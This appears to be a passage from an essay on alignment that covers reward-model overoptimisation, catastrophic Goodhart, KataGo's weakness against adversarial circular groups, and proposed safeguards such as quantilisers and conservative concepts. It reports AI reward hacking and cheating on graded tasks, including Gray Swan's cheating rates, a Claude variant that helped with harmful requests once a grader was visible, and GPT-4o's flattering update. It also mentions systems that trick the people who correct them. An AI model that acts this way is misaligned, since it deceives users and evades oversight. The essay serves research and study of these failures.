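Kwa and colleagues show that whether such a penalty can work in principle depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy score are. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The error has a light tail if, as $t$ grows, the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, and a heavy tail if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A bell curve has a light tail.

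Imagine a language model that raises the probability of responses with an error above $t$ = 10,000 to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error rises by at least 10. The divergence this requires is approximately

$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{P_0(X>t)}$$

where $P_0(X>t)$ is the probability of such a response under the starting model. If the tail is heavy and this probability is $1/t^3$, or one in a trillion, the divergence is only about 0.02. If the tail is light and the probability is $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10. With a heavy tail, choosing a larger $t$ makes the divergence smaller still, while the average error still rises by at least as much. Kwa and colleagues prove that the proxy score can then grow without limit as the divergence goes to zero. If extreme true values are rare, the true value in the meantime stays no better than the starting model's.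 They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty does protect, and relaxing it keeps raising the true value of the responses, with no eventual fall. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the errors are light-tailed but not independent, because the proxy scores very good and very bad responses perfectly and makes moderate errors on mediocre ones. If excellent responses are rare enough, almost every response with an extremely high score will be a mediocre one with a large error.

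To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two reward models. The scores mostly followed something close to a bell curve, which suggests light tails. The sequence from their token search was not a threat either, because writing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while producing a divergence of 13.35. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find a worse sequence.

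These findings seem to conflict with Gao's, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, so whatever earns a response an undeserved high score, such as padding when the proxy rewards length, also tends to make the response worse. If they are right, a reward model's errors do not need to be extreme to cause overoptimisation.

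The heavy-tail result proves that harmful models exist close to the starting model, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. Reinforcement learning would almost never sample a one-in-a-trillion response, and Lyu's results suggest that a flaw has to appear hundreds of times before it becomes dominant.

### Rewards in deployed models

Reward errors have also affected commercial models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Tests on a small number of users had looked favourable. The new reward may have measured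 users' immediate approval quite accurately, but that approval was the wrong target. Gao's experiment leaves out failures of this kind because it treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

Another case fits the pattern of a misjudged cue more closely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which first became noticeable with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained the models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users asked for it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for playful style scored responses that named such creatures higher than other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to responses without it. A person might well enjoy any one of these metaphors. The fault appears only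 over many conversations, so a reward that scores each response separately cannot detect it.

More capable models may learn about the grader itself. Gao and colleagues expected this to matter eventually but thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the usual version on others. It normally refused a harmful request but would help if the researchers said they would grade the result and made the grader visible.

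Rates of such behaviour vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios where they could get a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed. Models can exploit any faulty check in this way, including a simple program with a bug, so these rates are better evidence of how models respond to incentives than of whether learned concepts match human ones.

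### Go programs and circular groups

In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, whereas people can dispute what the right score would have been for most reward models. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays better than any person. It uses a network trained on games against itself to estimate who is winning and which moves are worth considering, and then searches ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of their games against it.

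The most instructive adversary got KataGo to form a group of stones that loops around and connects back to itself. KataGo did not detect the danger to the group, and the adversary surrounded and captured it. An expert player who analysed one of the games found that KataGo could have saved the group with a single move, as a person would easily have done. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs have trouble evaluating circular groups because these almost never arise in normal play.

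The positions are legal and a competent player can read them, so the error does not depend on changes too faint for people to notice. It recurs from game to game with the stones in different places, so it affects a type of position rather than a few isolated points. KataGo's network had learned something that agrees with the rules about which groups are safe in nearly all the positions it met in training, but not for circular groups. Looking ahead did not make up for this, because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the results.

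In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by training on positions with circular groups, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and using a network of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the circular group.

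## The argument from adversarial examples to learned human values

KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups costs it games of Go. Some researchers worry about the same kind of error in an AI system that has learned from examples what people value, and that then looks for plans which score highly on what it has learned. Their argument has three premises:

1. Learned concepts match human ones on familiar inputs but diverge from them elsewhere.
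2. Strong optimisation seeks out the places where they diverge.
3. An AI system would learn human values in much the same way as a classifier learns its categories.

If all three premises hold, a system that optimised hard for its learned version of human values would produce outcomes that score well but that people would reject. Adversarial examples are direct evidence for the first two, at least in image classifiers and reward models, but the third is an analogy.

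### Versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, gives a general version of the argument in *Goodhart's Curse*. Even if an AI system's estimates of outcomes' true value to people are right on average, they will be too high for some outcomes and too low for others. A system that picks the outcome with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

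In one of his examples, an agent chooses between ten actions. Five are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are each worth −20, and those estimates have a standard deviation of 100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate chooses a bad one about 90% of the time, even though its estimates are unbiased. A longer list of actions makes the problem worse, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of estimates.

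The curse does not affect every proxy. If $U$ and $V$ follow bell curves and are positively correlated, choosing the highest $U$ is still the best way to get a high $V$. Yudkowsky gives this counterexample and says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Kwa and colleagues have since worked out some of them for reward models. Adversarial examples are relevant to the curse because they show that learned models can have large errors that a simple search finds.

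Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI gives a more practical version in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or check it. Training the main system to get high scores from a flawed helper may teach it to exploit the flaws. This version doesn't require a model of human values as a whole. It also doesn't require a clever adversary, because ordinary training can search for the flaws.

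Gleave rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and for methods in which models help people judge other models' work. He rates it as low to medium for imitation learning, where a system copies human demonstrations and has no score to raise, but he expects imitation to reach only about human performance. He estimates a 20% chance that researchers solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. By "solved" he means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

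Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make networks classify correctly across the huge space of possible images. Making AI systems behave as people intend across all possible images and texts may be harder still. Image classification is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat, while the consequences of a plan may take years to appear. But its standard is also stricter, because every wrong label counts as a failure in robust accuracy, whereas a system could misjudge many outcomes slightly without doing anything terrible.

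### Whether different learners find the same concepts

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some divergence from the intended objective is unavoidable, because a model can only approximate the objective, it learns from limited examples, and training does not find the best possible weights. The size of the divergence still matters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values also differ. If an AI system's values fell within the range of human values, a future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by some other person.

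John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect learned concepts to differ only slightly from human ones. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners will arrive at the same ones. For example, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarise almost everything about the motions of a gas's many molecules that is relevant to events further away. Any system that has to predict how gases behave will find those quantities useful. If the same is true of concepts such as trees, cars and perhaps human values, an AI system could learn roughly the concepts people have without anyone specifying them.

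Huh, Cheung and colleagues reported evidence of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds placed the same items close together. The overlap grew as the models became more capable, but it reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing more in common. After they corrected for this, the overlap in close neighbours remained, but most of the broader convergence disappeared.

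These tests use ordinary inputs, and the argument from adversarial examples also implies agreement on those. The evidence from unusual inputs is less favourable to Wentworth's hypothesis. Attacks transfer between networks, which suggests that networks find some of the same patterns in their data, but people barely respond to those patterns. Networks also mostly fail to recognise one another's late-stage metamers. KataGo is an especially awkward case because its network learned the wrong concept of which stones a player can capture, even though the rules of Go define this precisely.

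The hypothesis could be right about a concept's central cases but give little information about its borderline cases. Two people can agree that every oak and pine is a tree and still disagree about whether a banana plant is one. An AI system might therefore do what people want if it stayed with central cases, but might fail to if it searched among borderline ones.

### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

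Much of the debate about optimisation uses human faces as an example. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single part could ruin the result. An AI system whose goals included nothing like boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never omit the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Models that learn from many examples make smaller errors, and she doubts that small errors in values would be disastrous.

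Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was not reassured and asked whether the image with the highest possible face score would look human. An image generator produces typical faces, but an AI system that plans needs a way to score outcomes so it can pick a good one.

Suppose that one in a million of a generator's images is a grotesque mistake that a face-scoring model rates above every real face. Someone who asks for a single image has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a grotesque one. But if they use the same generator and scoring model to make a billion images and keep the one with the highest score, they will almost certainly get a grotesque one, because the billion will include about a thousand of them.

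Experiments on classifiers partly support Soares's suspicion. The highest-scoring images for ordinary classifiers usually look like static or strange patterns, although robust training or a different search method, such as Fort and Whitaker's, can produce recognisable pictures. But CLIP also gives high scores to static, so the score alone does not distinguish recognisable pictures from static.

Sampling can also be hard to distinguish from maximising. In the comments on Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples and alignment, one reader describes a video game in which random button presses have less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of beating even the first boss. Suppose a model learns from a million random games and is then asked for a typical game with a very high score. In theory this request amounts to optimisation, but the model has never seen a successful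 game, so nothing in its training ensures that its answer will be any good. Requests for faces avoid this problem because the training data contain many faces. A request for a plan to do something that nobody has ever done is much more like the request for a high-scoring game.

Two further differences weaken the analogy with faces. People can judge a face at a glance, but a plan may look good and have bad consequences that nobody notices in time. Mistakes in faces also do little harm, so developers can correct them as they appear, whereas a single bad plan from a powerful system could do permanent damage. Grace's example still shows that machine learning can capture something too complicated for anyone to write down, which was much less obvious when Yudkowsky first made his argument. Many of her critics accept that a capable AI system would know what people value, but doubt that the part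 that chooses its actions would use an accurate version of that knowledge.

### Agents that search against an evaluator

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents that look for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest. Such an agent benefits from every mistake the evaluator makes, so its design sets it against the evaluator. He compares two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to fool her, but the first does not, because fooling her would not get any work done.

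On this view, an agent can have good values without a flawless test for them. A person who cares about a friend considers a few ways to make the friend happy, rather than searching every possible plan for the one that would most convince them that the friend is happy. They would be alarmed to learn that a plan worked only by deceiving them. The argument from adversarial examples would then show that such a search is a bad design, not that all systems that learn values share this danger.

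Grace similarly doubts that developers will want relentless maximisers. She describes systems that reliably pursue a goal in familiar ways without looking for strange new ones, and notes that employers often prefer staff who follow predictable rules. If extreme optimisation tends to go wrong, users have a commercial reason to avoid it.

However, developers also have a reason to want systems that can look beyond obvious solutions, because customers will pay for brilliant ones. One commenter on Davis's essay says that what a developer considers an exploited loophole may be a brilliant solution to a hard problem by the AI system's criteria. Even an agent that compares only a few plans selects for errors to some extent, although far less than one that compares billions.

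Turner's proposal also leaves a problem in the training process. Even if an agent never searches for flaws in an evaluator, reinforcement learning does so when developers use it to shape the agent, as in the overoptimisation of reward models. The agent could then come to sincerely value something slightly wrong.

Gleave discusses a training method that directs the search away from such flaws. Developers start with a model that imitates people, then have it answer harder questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones. Because the model is optimizing for good answers, it has an incentive to avoid questions that the copies would answer badly. However, if one copy does make a mistake, the error can spread to all the copies that depend on its answer.

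### Values as habits of behaviour

A classifier gives every input a score, and an optimiser can raise that score. Today's language models mostly don't store their values as a score like this. Training gives them tendencies to act in certain ways, which may not amount to a single number the model tries to increase. Whether these tendencies resemble a classifier depends partly on how they carry over to new situations.

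Evidence from Anthropic in 2026 is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

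The direct training failed much as a classifier does when it learns an accidental feature of its data. A model that has learned only how to behave in one kind of fictional dilemma has not learned what the dilemmas have in common. The advice training carried over better, even though advising someone about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. This suggests training can teach a model something broader than the cases it has seen.

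The broader success may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that the effects of alignment training often carry over badly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports the premise that learned values can match human values on familiar inputs and diverge elsewhere. In these cases, the difference appeared without an optimiser searching for it.

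Both findings concern how models behave in situations that researchers chose, so they don't show what a determined search would find. Optimised strings can make language models comply with requests they were trained to refuse, so habits have adversarial inputs too. But an outsider searches for those strings, whereas the argument about learned values needs the system's own planning, or its training, to lead it to the inputs on which its values fail.

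### Whether better training removes the errors

If learned values behave like a classifier, the argument also depends on how far training can correct them. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this in a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to have "weird squiggles" in what they learn, the kind that adversarial examples expose. He would have been happy for Goodfellow to receive a billion dollars to work on the problem, but he predicted that Goodfellow would not find a competitive training method without such squiggles before people tried to build human-level AI by machine learning. He also expected that more computing power alone would not remove them.

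Christiano thought that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most ordinary images correctly. He expected adversarial training to work if the network had enough of both.

Davis cautiously sides with Christiano. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues impressed him because changes designed to mislead a robust network also changed what people saw. If an attack can mislead a network only by also changing what people see, the network's boundary must be close to theirs, at least where the attack crosses it. Davis takes this as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive methods may be able to remove the squiggles.

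Evidence since the exchange partly supports each side. Bartoldson and colleagues project that enough computation would bring robust accuracy close to the human level, which is roughly what Christiano's view implies. But the computation required is enormous, and published networks remain far below that level, so Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far. Reznik and colleagues also found images on which robust classifiers and people clearly disagree, after dropping the requirement that the images stay close to a photograph.

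Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, raises a different problem in the comments on Davis's essay. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each altered input. With photographs, researchers allow small changes to the pixels and copy the original label. Neither step works for plans, because a powerful optimiser could propose any plan, and no standard measure of distance guarantees that a plan similar to a good one is also good. A safe bridge design may differ by a single line from one that lacks a crucial support. Dai suspects that adversarial training makes a network rely less on particular features without correcting whatever made it learn the wrong ones.

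### Conservative concepts

Another response is to accept that the learned concept has errors and keep the system away from them. In *Conservative concept*, Yudkowsky proposes having an AI system learn a rule that is simple but also counts as few things as possible as examples. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of an unknown category. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits them, but it also admits −1 and numbers with billions of digits. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and admits far fewer. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits the fewest but cannot recognise anything new.

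His practical example is a machine that has to make a burrito. If it learns the simplest rule that separates five burritos from five other things, that rule may not exclude poison. Its developers could show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and label it as a bad example, but the machine might still allow ricin. A conservative rule would exclude both poisons without anyone listing them, because none of the five good burritos contained any. The same idea applies to methods. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than build microscopic machines to assemble a burrito.

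This caution excludes good things along with bad ones. A new medicine is unlike existing ones, and many of the improvements people hope for from AI would look strange today. Typical things can also be unsafe. *Conservative concept* suggests that a conservative planner with the goal of making people smile might give them heroin, an existing drug, instead of inventing a new one.

A rule that accepts only images with pixel values close to those of known examples would accept an adversarially altered photograph of a cat, because alterations within the usual limits leave the pixels extremely close to the original. The rule has to measure closeness in terms of what matters to people, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of this kind for images would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Yudkowsky wants the rule to apply to the burrito itself and not to pictures of it, since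 a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. That is sensible, but the system would then also have to learn an accurate model of burritos.

A comment on the website Arbital, *To me, the most natural way*, proposes that a system should make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given its uncertainty about what people mean by the word, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. This would rule out many bizarre extremes. But it relies on the system's probabilities, and ordinary classifiers have assigned more than 99% confidence to their labels for images that people cannot recognise.

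### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits the amount of optimisation instead. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share $q$. With $q$ at 1%, it picks from the best hundredth and does not go looking for the single best action. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

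$$P_{\text{quantiliser}}(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{1}{q}\,P_{\text{base}}(\text{catastrophe})$$

If the base distribution leads to catastrophe one time in a million, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds no matter how badly the system estimates value, even if it rates the catastrophe above everything else.

The drift penalty used to train language models gives no such guarantee. In the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe, a KL divergence of only 0.02 was enough to raise a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1% could raise it to at most one in ten billion.

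The drawback is weaker performance. If estimated values follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth about 4.9. Setting $q$ to one in a million would capture the extra value, but the limit on the probability of catastrophe in the example would rise to 100%. The formula also limits the chance of choosing a good plan. With $q$ at 1%, a brilliant plan that people would try one time in a trillion is still extremely unlikely to be chosen.

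The guarantee also weakens when a system acts many times. If it applies the 1% rule separately to each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become up to $100^{10}$ times as likely, because the increases multiply. The base distribution must also be safe, and one based on human behaviour may not be, because people sometimes do dangerous things, including trying to build unrestricted maximisers. One comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* nevertheless argues that the post is too dismissive of quantilisers, because they optimise while being much less subject to the curse.

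### Asking people about unfamiliar cases

*Conservative concept* suggests that a planner could also mark the unusual steps in an otherwise good plan and ask the user about them. This would allow some new methods without giving the system complete freedom. It would also slow the system down, because it would have to wait for an answer more often as its work became more original.

The system must also recognise which cases are unfamiliar. *Goodhart's Curse* describes an AI system that defines human values in terms of what human brains want. At first it knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as useful evidence. Later it studies a brain in detail and concludes that brains want heroin most. It is now certain, so someone shouting "stop" does not change its conclusion. The definition was wrong from the start, and only the system's ignorance had kept people safe. A system that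 never became certain might avoid this mistake, but it might also be too cautious to do anything useful.

Even well-chosen questions take time and money to answer. Dai points out that current learning methods need many examples, so a system that asked people about arbitrary situations during training would be slow and expensive. Targeted questions can cost much less. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 adversarial responses to repair a reward model against one attack. But they could tell that those responses were bad, and people may be unable to tell whether a complicated plan is bad.

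People's answers may be wrong in ways that an optimiser can exploit. Dai takes the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that human judgement has adversarial inputs too, and finds it alarming to treat that judgement as the final standard. A misleading picture of a dog is very different from a misleading plan for an economy. People can take time over a plan, discuss it and change their minds, but they also have far more to get wrong. Gleave warns that a system in training might learn to trick the people who correct it, or might exploit a reward model faster than they can respond. Help from AI assistants would make people harder to fool, but it would not protect against a case that misleads both the person and the assistant.
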